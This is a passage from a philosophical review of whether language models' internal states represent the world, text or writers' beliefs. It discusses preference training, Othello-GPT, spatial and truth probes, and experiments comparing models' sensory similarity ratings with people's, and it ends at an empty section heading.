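What counts as success for a language model depends on its training. Prediction training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a model has had only this training, completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still count as a success even if the government had since moved to Kraków. Williams leaves open that such a model could have states about Poland. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the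 truth. It might instead rely on word statistics throughout.

An experiment could help decide between these possibilities, because the city that appears most often with a country's name is not always its capital. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Williams suggests changing a model's activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then changing them to match the word statistics instead, and comparing how each change affects the model's success. For a model trained only on prediction, success would mean giving higher probabilities to the tokens that people write.

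A third hidden cause may explain this kind of success better than either the facts or the word statistics. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney". Once we know what a writer believes and wants to say, the facts usually make no further difference to the text:

Pr(text | belief and fact) = Pr(text | belief)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 passages about Australia's capital come from people who believe it is Canberra, and 100 from people who believe it is Sydney. A model that tracks only the fact can do no better than give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 every time, for an average error of about 0.33. A model that can infer from the earlier sentences what the writer believes can get the error close to zero. So even if the argument from compact storage shows that models represent more than word statistics, it supports content about writers' beliefs at least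 as well as content about Australia.

The best argument that language models represent the world, and not only what people say about it, is that many writers' beliefs have a common source. If thousands of people who never met all believe that Canberra is the capital, the simplest explanation is that it is. A model may then need to store less if it keeps that one fact and a list of exceptions than if it tracks what each writer believes. This is plausible for capitals, but less so for subjects on which most people are wrong in the same way or most writing is fiction.

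### Do raters supply facts or opinions?

Coelho Mollo and Millière have more confidence in their argument from preference training:

1. When raters judge answers by their factual accuracy, they prefer the accurate ones.
2. Training then makes accurate answers more probable, and keeps the internal states that help to produce them.
3. Those states help because they carry information about the facts.
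4. So they have the function of carrying that information, and they are about the facts.

The model doesn't have to be right all the time, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

The dispute is over step 3, and a common training method called direct preference optimization shows why. Suppose a rater sees the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" and prefers "Canberra". Let r be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, divided by the factor for the rejected one. With the method's one adjustable setting at 1, the error is

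error = −ln [r / (1 + r)]

Before this training, r is 1 and the error is about 0.69. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.3, the probabilities change by factors of 1.5 and 0.6. Their ratio, r, is then 2.5, and the error falls to about 0.34. The formula contains the probabilities of the two texts and a record of which one the rater preferred, so if the rater had mistakenly preferred "Sydney", it would have pushed the weights toward "Sydney".

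*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses teleosemantics to argue against the claim that language models' states are about the world. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that a rater compares a text with her own beliefs, so the connection to the world is hers and the model receives only her verdict.

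Williams takes the opposite side on this point. Raters reject false answers because they are false, so truth is among the causes of what the model ends up doing. That seems right about a rater who looks things up. But the truth affects the model only through what the rater comes to think, which makes this case the reverse of the frog's, whose meal depends on the fly and not on the retinal image. Once a rater has formed an opinion, the facts make no further difference to the reward:

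Pr(reward | answer, opinion and fact) = Pr(reward | answer and opinion)

If content goes with whatever success finally depends on, as in Millikan's theory, preference training seems to favor content about opinions.

The effect of preference training depends largely on what kinds of mistakes raters make. Suppose they judge 95 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes on the other 5 percent are random, a model can't learn to predict them, so its best strategy is to track the facts. But if most raters share the same misconceptions, a model that learns those misconceptions will win more approval than an accurate one. Preference training is therefore stronger evidence that a model has content about the world when raters consult reference works than when they rely on first impressions. A program that runs a model's code and counts the tests it passes has no opinions for the model to match,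 but it checks only facts about software.

The argument that language models represent people's opinions also seems to prove too much. A pupil who learns capitals for a test gets marks for agreeing with the teacher, yet ends up with beliefs about Australia, not about the teacher. Cojocariu could answer that the pupil had contact with the world before the lesson, whereas a model never had any. That difference may be important, but if the argument depends on it, then rewarding agreement with people's opinions is not enough on its own to make a state represent those opinions.

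Grindrod finds it odd that preference training, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content.

Their theory has an awkward consequence, which they accept. If a model trained only to predict text ended up, by an extraordinary coincidence, with exactly the same weights as a model that also had preference training, the two would answer every question the same way. Yet any states that owe their content to preference training in one model would lack that content in the other. Anyone who accepts the usual teleosemantic conclusion about Swampman should accept this consequence too, but it gives those who reject that conclusion another reason to do so.

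### Can a model represent what people say?

According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a system can be competent about the world without having states that are about it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a model's good answers about mugs are weak evidence that any of its states are about mugs.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks what a language model represents if we treat it like a map or a scientific model, and reaches a related conclusion. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist mistakenly uses it to navigate Brussels, so the user's intentions don't determine what it represents. Ruyant looks instead to norms of appropriate use, which the makers of a model help to establish. Developers of language models filter out insults and sexual vocabulary, score texts by their resemblance to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and train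 the result to sound like a helpful assistant. Ruyant argues that such a model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, most of which nobody has written. When it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object.

That answer could be correct and still not settle what the model's internal states are about. Ruyant asks what a public tool represents for its users, and a map has no internal states that guide its behavior. One of Ruyant's arguments also applies better to outputs than to activations. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment like "ired" doesn't stand for anything in the world. But later layers can combine the fragments, just as human vision combines responses to separate points of light.

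The view that a language model's internal states represent people's beliefs rather than the world has a difficulty. The belief that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is about Warsaw. If a model's state identifies that belief by what it is about, the model must be able to represent Warsaw, which the view denies. If the state identifies the belief as whatever makes people write "Warsaw" after certain words, the state is hard to distinguish from one that represents text.

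One possible reply is that the beliefs determine when the state is accurate, even though the model has no concept of belief. The toad's state might be about worms in much the same way, without the toad having a concept of a worm. On this view, the censored version of the Warsaw story still separates beliefs from text, but a text-only model could not track the beliefs in that case because no trace of them would reach it. Content about beliefs is therefore most plausible where people write what they think, which is also where it is hardest to distinguish from content about what they write.

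### Borrowed names

You can refer to Shakespeare although you never met him, because your use of his name goes back through teachers and books to people who did. Ostertag (2025) observes that many philosophers since Saul Kripke have thought some account of this kind is inevitable. On such an account, language models seem able to refer to him easily too, since they got the name from us. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that whether models can do this depends on whether they belong to our speech community. Kripke also required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Whether a model intends anything is at least as hard to determine as what its states are about.

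In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that text can borrow its meaning from earlier text without anyone intending it to. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare. A program that copies single words at random from human texts can also produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to him. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is meaningless, because the words came together by chance. A modern language model's sentences, by contrast, make sense because the sentences in its training data did. If it had learned from gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this dependence is enough to give even its new sentences a borrowed meaning.

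Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem about new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for the person and describe them. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but no writer had used it for him, so the model had no earlier use to rely on. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the raters, the developers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader, and find a problem with each. They argue that raters can't be the source because models without preference training could probably do the task well enough. The puzzle would disappear if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own. Some philosophers would say it does, because they think a system has beliefs whenever beliefs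 explain its behavior well.

A defender of borrowing can reply more simply that the new name "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre by way of older phrases. "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" have borrowed meanings, and together they are nearly enough to identify him. This reply works less well for Lederman and Mahowald's other example, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because no earlier text describes that picture.

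These examples concern the words a model produces rather than its internal states. The photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet even though no state of the photocopier represents anything. Borrowing reference can give a model the causal link that Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires, but it doesn't show that training selected any internal state to carry the information.

Cojocariu thinks the causal link between the world and a language model is the wrong kind. A fly controls the frog's detector while the fly is there, whereas the fires people wrote about are only distant causes of the model's weights. On this view, teleosemantics works for frogs because the animal that has the states also goes hungry when they are wrong. With a language model, the raters are in contact with the world, and the model is only trained to satisfy them.

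Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. To them, "outside" soon means a deadly near-vacuum and "storm" means dust, but the model will keep recommending that they step outside for fresh air until their own writing enters its training data. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

The comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion. A map of Earth taken to Mars is still a map of Earth, just as Ruyant's map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon in Brussels. A letter from a grandmother in Ohio could contain the same advice about fresh air, and that advice would be bad on Mars because it is about going outdoors. The example does show that the model's states don't follow changes in its surroundings, but most of our beliefs about Shakespeare don't follow changes in our surroundings either, and they are still about Shakespeare.

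### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither pictures nor a robot body is necessary for reference, since text-only models can achieve it through training, and that neither is sufficient. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, links words to images. But its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking things in the world. Other systems attach an image network to a trained language model without changing the language model's weights. They argue that these systems keep whatever reference the language model already had but gain none from the pictures.

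They say the same about SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break a spoken request into steps. The robot's failures, such as dropping a sponge, never change the language model. But when developers train a single network on images, instructions and movements together, as with RT-2, training keeps the states that help the robot act.

Their treatment of CLIP is hard to reconcile with their treatment of Othello. They accept that a network can come to represent the board because doing so helps it predict moves. Tracking the objects in a photograph should likewise help a network find the right caption. Perhaps matching captions is easier and a network can do it with cruder cues, but we can't determine whether CLIP learned to do it that way just from the fact that its training rewarded only matches.

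Cojocariu agrees that images are neither necessary nor sufficient, but on the grounds that what matters is how a system learns. A child becomes acquainted with cats one encounter at a time, from a particular place and with something at stake, and then learns the word "cat" for them. Processing large batches of data in parallel doesn't produce that acquaintance, whether the data are sentences or photographs, and adding a camera only gives the system more data. Since encountering a cat requires some way of sensing it, Cojocariu can't mean that a mind could do without senses. The view also goes well beyond the theories of content used in the rest of this debate, none of which requires that learning be serial or that the learner have something at stake. Cojocariu doesn't explain why a network that learned from the same encounters in parallel would represent something else.

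In a post they wrote after the final version appeared, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models' states may have content that doesn't match human concepts. Training rewards models for things that never mattered to any animal, so models may sort the world in ways that we don't. For example, a state might track what an encyclopedia would probably say about a city, which depends partly on the city itself, partly on what educated people believe and partly on how encyclopedias are worded. Nothing in these theories guarantees that training will separate these three factors.

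## What do experiments on language models show about what their states track?

Suppose an experimenter has found a direction in a language model's activations that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Peru". The experimenter then checks where a false claim that is widely believed and common in print falls along it, such as the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. This claim should fall near the sentence about France if the direction tracks common wording or popular belief, and near the sentence about Peru if it tracks fact.

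The brain claim can't separate wording from belief, but other statements can:

| Statement | Common in print | Widely believed | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use only a tenth of their brains | Yes | Yes | No |
| The moon is made of green cheese | Yes | No | No |
| A piano weighs more than a postage stamp | No | Yes | Yes |
| Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday | Yes | No | Yes |

(The chance of a shared birthday is just over half, but most people guess much lower until they see the calculation.)

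Even with a long list of such statements, a result near "Peru" would fit either a state about brains or a state about what encyclopedias say. Much of what is printed about the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is debunking, so a model could learn from wording alone that careful writers reject it. A text-only model also cannot respond to a fact that left no trace in any text, as with the censored news from Poland. It therefore helps to look for facts that nobody wrote down but that a model could work out from its text.

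### A board nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole line, so a disc can change color many times. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid.

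After training, the move the model rated most probable was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small network, misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained model misclassified at least 25 percent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the possibility that such a probe extracts the list of moves from the activations and computes the board itself. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported that one disc had flipped. They then compared the model's top predictions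 with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were checked against the altered board.

Later work strengthened the result. Linear probes had failed in 2022, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found the board layout in all of them.

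None of this favors distal content by itself, because the moves determine the board. If m is the list of moves and b is the board, the rules of Othello supply a function f such that

b = f(m)

A red mug and a white one can produce the same pixels, but a list of Othello moves determines the board. A state that is active when there is a black disc on square E6 could therefore mean that E6 is black, or that the list of moves is one of those after which E6 is black. These two contents are accurate in exactly the same games, so any mistake the model makes is a mistake on both readings. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature and the system uses that information to produce robust behavior. Othello-GPT's states seem to meet these conditions, but the conditions allow the feature to be part of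 the input, and Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent text or the world.

Half of the interventions somewhat support the view that the model's states represent the board. In these 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, yet the model's predictions still fit it, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. A state that represented the list of moves would have to represent a list that can't exist, whereas the board could be set up by hand. A defender of token content can reply that the model has a separate state for each square, and that the experimenters combined properties that no single list of moves has. This reading is possible but more awkward.

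A better test would use games in which the actual board differs from the one implied by the list of moves. Suppose that in some training games a player's sleeve flips a disc and nobody records it. Later moves would then make sense only on the changed board. If the model's state for that disc changed as those moves came in, it would be tracking something that the earlier moves and the rules don't determine.

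### Reading a map off place names

A list of moves determines the state of a board, but the name "Lima" doesn't determine where Lima is. If a model's activations for the name contain the location, the model must have learned it in training. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models names that included those of 39,585 places worldwide and 37,539 historical figures. They fitted linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each figure's year of death from the activation at the last token of the name. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for years of death, and only 0.36 for places within New York City.

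Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had a separate feature for each country and no other information about location, a probe could learn to give the feature for Peru the latitude of central Peru, and so on for every country. Its predictions would then look like a map of the world. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe tended to put places in those countries in the right direction from other places but in the wrong spot. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

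Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors of the kind that Word2Vec learns, with no network to process the name. A second set of vectors, trained on Wikipedia, gives each place or person its own row, so that two towns with the same name don't share one. These are the results for the items that have such a row:

| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
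|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Vectors for places and people | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

So a probe can estimate a place's longitude fairly well from word vectors, without a language model. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American university names such as "purdue" and "ucla". Together these associations narrow down the longitude, even though none of the words specifies one.

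Predictions can also have a high R² without distinguishing between towns in the same country. Barenholtz calculated that placing every town at the average position of its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models achieved. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places.

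*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why word statistics are enough. Writers mention two places or two times together more often when they are close. Suppose three towns lie along a road, and a body of text mentions the first and second together 40 times, the second and third 40 times, and the first and third 10 times. We can infer from these counts alone that the second town is in the middle. The paper proves that such a pattern lets linear probes recover coordinates in simple word-embedding models, and finds that the theory's predictions also hold in larger models.

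These controls remove an argument for distal content without giving a reason to favor token content. Writers mention neighboring towns together because the towns are neighbors, so the word counts also carry information about geography. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) overstates the case for distal content when it counts similar signals as grounded information about the world, since it acknowledges that changes in grammar might explain how its method dates texts.

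The comparison also slightly favors the static vectors because, as Barenholtz points out, they come with the right place already identified, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name like "Springfield" refers to. Pythia and the place vectors have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Since R² penalizes large errors heavily, Pythia must usually be closer but occasionally very far off.

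Barenholtz's method can't address interventions. Williams describes one by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who isolated the change in activations that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", although 37 percent of the attempts had no effect. The model therefore seems to use a general relation between countries and capitals. But their names are related in a matching way in text, so the experiment doesn't determine whether the model's states are about the relation between the places or the relation between their names.

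The same control applies to claims about inner states. Other researchers had found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and neutral events. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of each sentence's words and got 0.85 to 0.88, which is clearly worse, but nothing in such an average could plausibly feel pain.

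### Two routes to the same corner

A state for a street corner should pass a test like the one for color constancy. The model should be in that state whichever route the taxi took to get there. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with models trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "East" and "North". Some models learned from the shortest routes between places, and others from random routes.

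The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between 97 percent of new pairs of places. The researchers then checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. They also forced the model to take random detours.

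| Training routes | Probe finds the corner | Same-corner score (out of 1) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 97% |

A street map reconstructed from the second model's routes has streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that cross other streets. Occasional random errors can't explain these flaws, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate.

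A model's legal next turns are weak evidence that it has the correct map, because most wrong maps allow them too. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four played on a board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

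These failures don't prove that the models' states are about tokens, since a bad map of Manhattan is still a map of Manhattan. But the main reason to prefer a distal reading is that one thing in the world accounts for many different inputs, and in the model trained on shortest routes, the street corner often doesn't account for them. This problem wasn't apparent from the model's probe score of 91 percent. The choice of training routes also mattered, as lighting did for Flachot and colleagues' color networks, where only varied training produced constancy.

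The same test gave mixed results for Othello-GPT. The copy trained on random games usually allowed the same moves after different openings that led to the same board, while a copy trained on championship games did not. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label, trained models further on a few examples and looked at how they labelled other boards. The models were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

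A state that groups boards by their legal moves tracks which moves could come next in the list, so it is closer to the tokens than a state that tracks the board itself. However, further training shows what a model most easily learns next, which may differ from what its states tracked before. The interventions on Othello-GPT tested its states directly, and changing a single disc in the represented board had the predicted effect.

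### Ellipses and forces

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the planets and their sun as tokens. Its predictions of the next positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Part of the task may have been unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path but does affect the force on it. That doesn't excuse the three formulas that leave out distance altogether.

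Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the rows of numbers representing neighboring bins were no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after training, the rows gave only a rough map of positions, a poor basis for a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to them during training to keep small errors from building up.

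The result then depended on how many past positions the model received. With a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal states that correspond to Newton's forces. A network trained on prediction can therefore learn to track forces, but it can also predict well without doing so.

The orbit experiments matter less than they may seem to for deciding whether a model's states represent tokens or the world. The elliptical shape of a planet's path and the force between the planet and the sun are both features of the world. A model that fits ellipses may represent the planet's motion without representing the force that explains it. As with the toad's cells, the question is which property of the object the state represents.

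### Which statements count as true?

Experimenters find the direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Peru" by fitting a probe to hundreds of simple statements that they know to be true or false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that such probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, since models learn by imitating what people write. There may not be a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that the common methods don't yield a direction that transfers reliably to other statements. They also found a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false.

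*Social Priors* (2026) tested how a truth probe behaves after a model is trained on new claims. The researchers fitted a probe to one model's activations for statements about cities and Spanish translations, then kept it fixed. They trained copies of the model, each on texts describing one of four worlds. In every copy, the probe still worked on ordinary statements, ranking true ones above false ones at least 94 percent of the time. When the researchers negated the claims about the worlds, the probe's scores fell for the world a copy was trained on and rose for the other three, in all 12 cases they could test.

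So the direction follows what a model's training texts assert, even when the texts given to different copies conflict. This doesn't favor the token reading, because all three hypotheses predict that a model's states will follow the text when text is its only source. A person who reads only one newspaper will also believe what it prints, and those beliefs are still about the world. Experiments with text that the model has reason to discount, such as fiction or acting, are more informative.

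Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closest to the three-way test. They had models play historical figures and compared two kinds of statement that are false today, claims the person would have accepted and claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that Victorian physicists thought filled space.

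On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the average score of claims the character would have accepted by only 0.05, to 0.43. When someone challenged such a claim, the model stood by it just 14 percent of the time. If the probe's direction tracked whatever text is likely in the present context, the score should have risen much more, because sentences about the aether are likely when the model is playing Darwin. Claims the character would have rejected scored nearly as high, so most of the 0.43 probably comes from the kind of statement being scored, rather than from the claims having once been popular.

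The model also carried information about what people of the era believed. A second probe could separate the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it does mean that the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say.

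Other kinds of training moved the truth direction more. Longer training meant to instill a character raised the accepted falsehoods by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 percent of the time. The largest change came from training on bad medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated ways. It raised false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28. None of the three simple hypotheses predicts this shift, because the medical texts were about something else and the statements had not become true or more widely believed. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that such training changes the model's worldview, while ordinary role-play only selects a character. They also warn that the probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

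Their experiment separates today's facts from past beliefs, but not from what educated people believe today, since they agree that there is no aether. To separate those, the statements would have to include current misconceptions like the one about the brain. Researchers could record how often writers assert each of several hundred statements, what share of people accept it in a survey and whether it is true, then estimate how much each of these contributes to the probe score.

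Even if truth contributed most, the direction might still be tracking what careful writers say. Testing models on comparisons that nobody has made would avoid this problem. For two small villages picked at random from the same country, probably no one has written which lies farther north. The names alone don't determine the answer, but a model with a good enough map could work it out. Llama-2-7B's weak ordering of places within countries suggests that it would often get the answer wrong. Newer and larger models may do better, and the test would require few resources.

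## Can text alone supply the properties that sensory character needs?

If a language model could work out from its text which of two villages lies farther north, it would know something about the villages without having seen them. Learning facts about red in a similar way would not be enough for an experience of red, according to representationalists, because they hold that the experience consists in representing red in the special way that seeing does.

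A text-only model might learn the structure of color similarities, for example that orange is more like red than like blue. It might also have states that refer to the colors themselves. Finally, it might represent something as red in the sensory way. A well-read person who has been blind from birth seems to have the first two of these but not the third.

### Eighteen color words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the perceptual structure of color in three language models. They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 Munsell chips. For each of the 18 most common color words, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips people gave that name. They also put the words into sentences like "the skirt is red", ran the sentences through the models and averaged the activations for each word.

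They then used Kendall's tau to check whether the two sets of similarities had the same order. If red and orange are more alike than red and blue in both sets, the sets agree on that comparison. Tau is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The best layer of BERT, one of the three models, scored 0.24 on these sentences, so the sets agreed on about 62 percent of comparisons and disagreed on 38 percent.

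The match is loose but not accidental, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. It came mostly from broad groups. Violet, for instance, was close to purple, lavender and pink in both sets and far from black, gray and olive, but the order within such groups didn't reliably match. Static word vectors scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. As with the positions of towns, most of this structure seems to be recoverable from which words appear near each other.

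A second test gave higher scores, but it is weaker evidence than those scores suggest. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict each chip's CIELAB position. A chip has no activation of its own, so they blended the activations for its names in proportion to how many people used each one, such as 40 parts "green" to 11 parts "blue". Neighboring chips have similar blends, so the probe could place a new chip correctly between familiar ones even if the activations for "green" and "blue" were random numbers. That would explain why simple counts of neighboring words scored 0.70 to 0.72 on this test, not far below BERT's 0.76.

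A more informative test would leave out every chip that people call orange, and then check where the probe puts orange. A similar test could show what text contributes to a model that later gets a camera. Developers could use pictures to teach the model the names of all the colors except orange, then ask it to pick out something orange. For comparison, they could train a second model on text in which a program had swapped the color words at random. If the first model did better, the difference would come from what ordinary text had taught it about where orange belongs.

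### Similarity ratings on request

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*) compare learning about the senses from text to reconstructing the senses of a vanished alien species from its written archive. They asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli in six "modalities", four of which belong to hearing, and compared the ratings with people's.

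| Stimuli | Highest reported correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colors | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Musical instruments | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it seems, because when the researchers split the human raters into two halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of only 0.46.

The result for colors is less impressive, because the models received each color as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for red. The three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is (255, 0, 0), orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The distance from red to orange is 165, and the distance from red to blue is about 361, so a program that only calculated these distances would also rate orange as more similar to red than blue is. In addition, the color ratings came from an old published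 study that may have been in the training text, and every prompt included three human ratings as examples.

Arithmetic on the color codes can't explain all of the results, though. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colors and asked it to name them in Russian, it divided the blues into *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue), as Russian speakers do. It used *goluboy* for 33 colors and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers used them for 26 and 29. The codes were the same in English and Russian, so the model must have drawn on how speakers of each language use their color words.

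GPT-4 was also trained on images, but this probably wasn't why it did well. Its lead over the other models was about the same for colors as for pitch, taste and consonants, and images don't help much with pitch.

The models' explanations show how a model could give humanlike ratings without hearing anything. GPT-4 justified its pitch ratings by citing octaves and frequency ratios, and its consonant ratings by citing where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound. Textbooks on music and phonetics contain these facts, so a deaf person who had studied those textbooks could give similar ratings.

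### How much do you smell a flower?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested many more concepts, giving four models about 4,442 words and the same questions that people had answered in two large surveys. Seven questions were about qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six were about how much people experience it through each sense, and five were about how much they act on it with parts of the body such as the hands or feet.

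Since people disagree about such questions, Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of questions on which they found no clear sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
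| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the questions most closely tied to vision. The strength of a question's tie to vision accounted for 70 percent of the variation in that improvement, compared with 26 percent for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in more than their exposure to pictures, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of that exposure. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings are closer to people's. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's answers about the rest. Part of the gap may therefore be missing information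 that more text, or better use of it, could supply.

The survey questions are about how much people experience a flower by smelling it, not what a flower smells like, so the gap doesn't measure missing sensory representation. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn to answer correctly. The text-only models' low scores suggest that even their secondhand knowledge of the senses was incomplete, but perfect scores wouldn't have shown that they had more than secondhand knowledge.

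### Marigolds and polar bears

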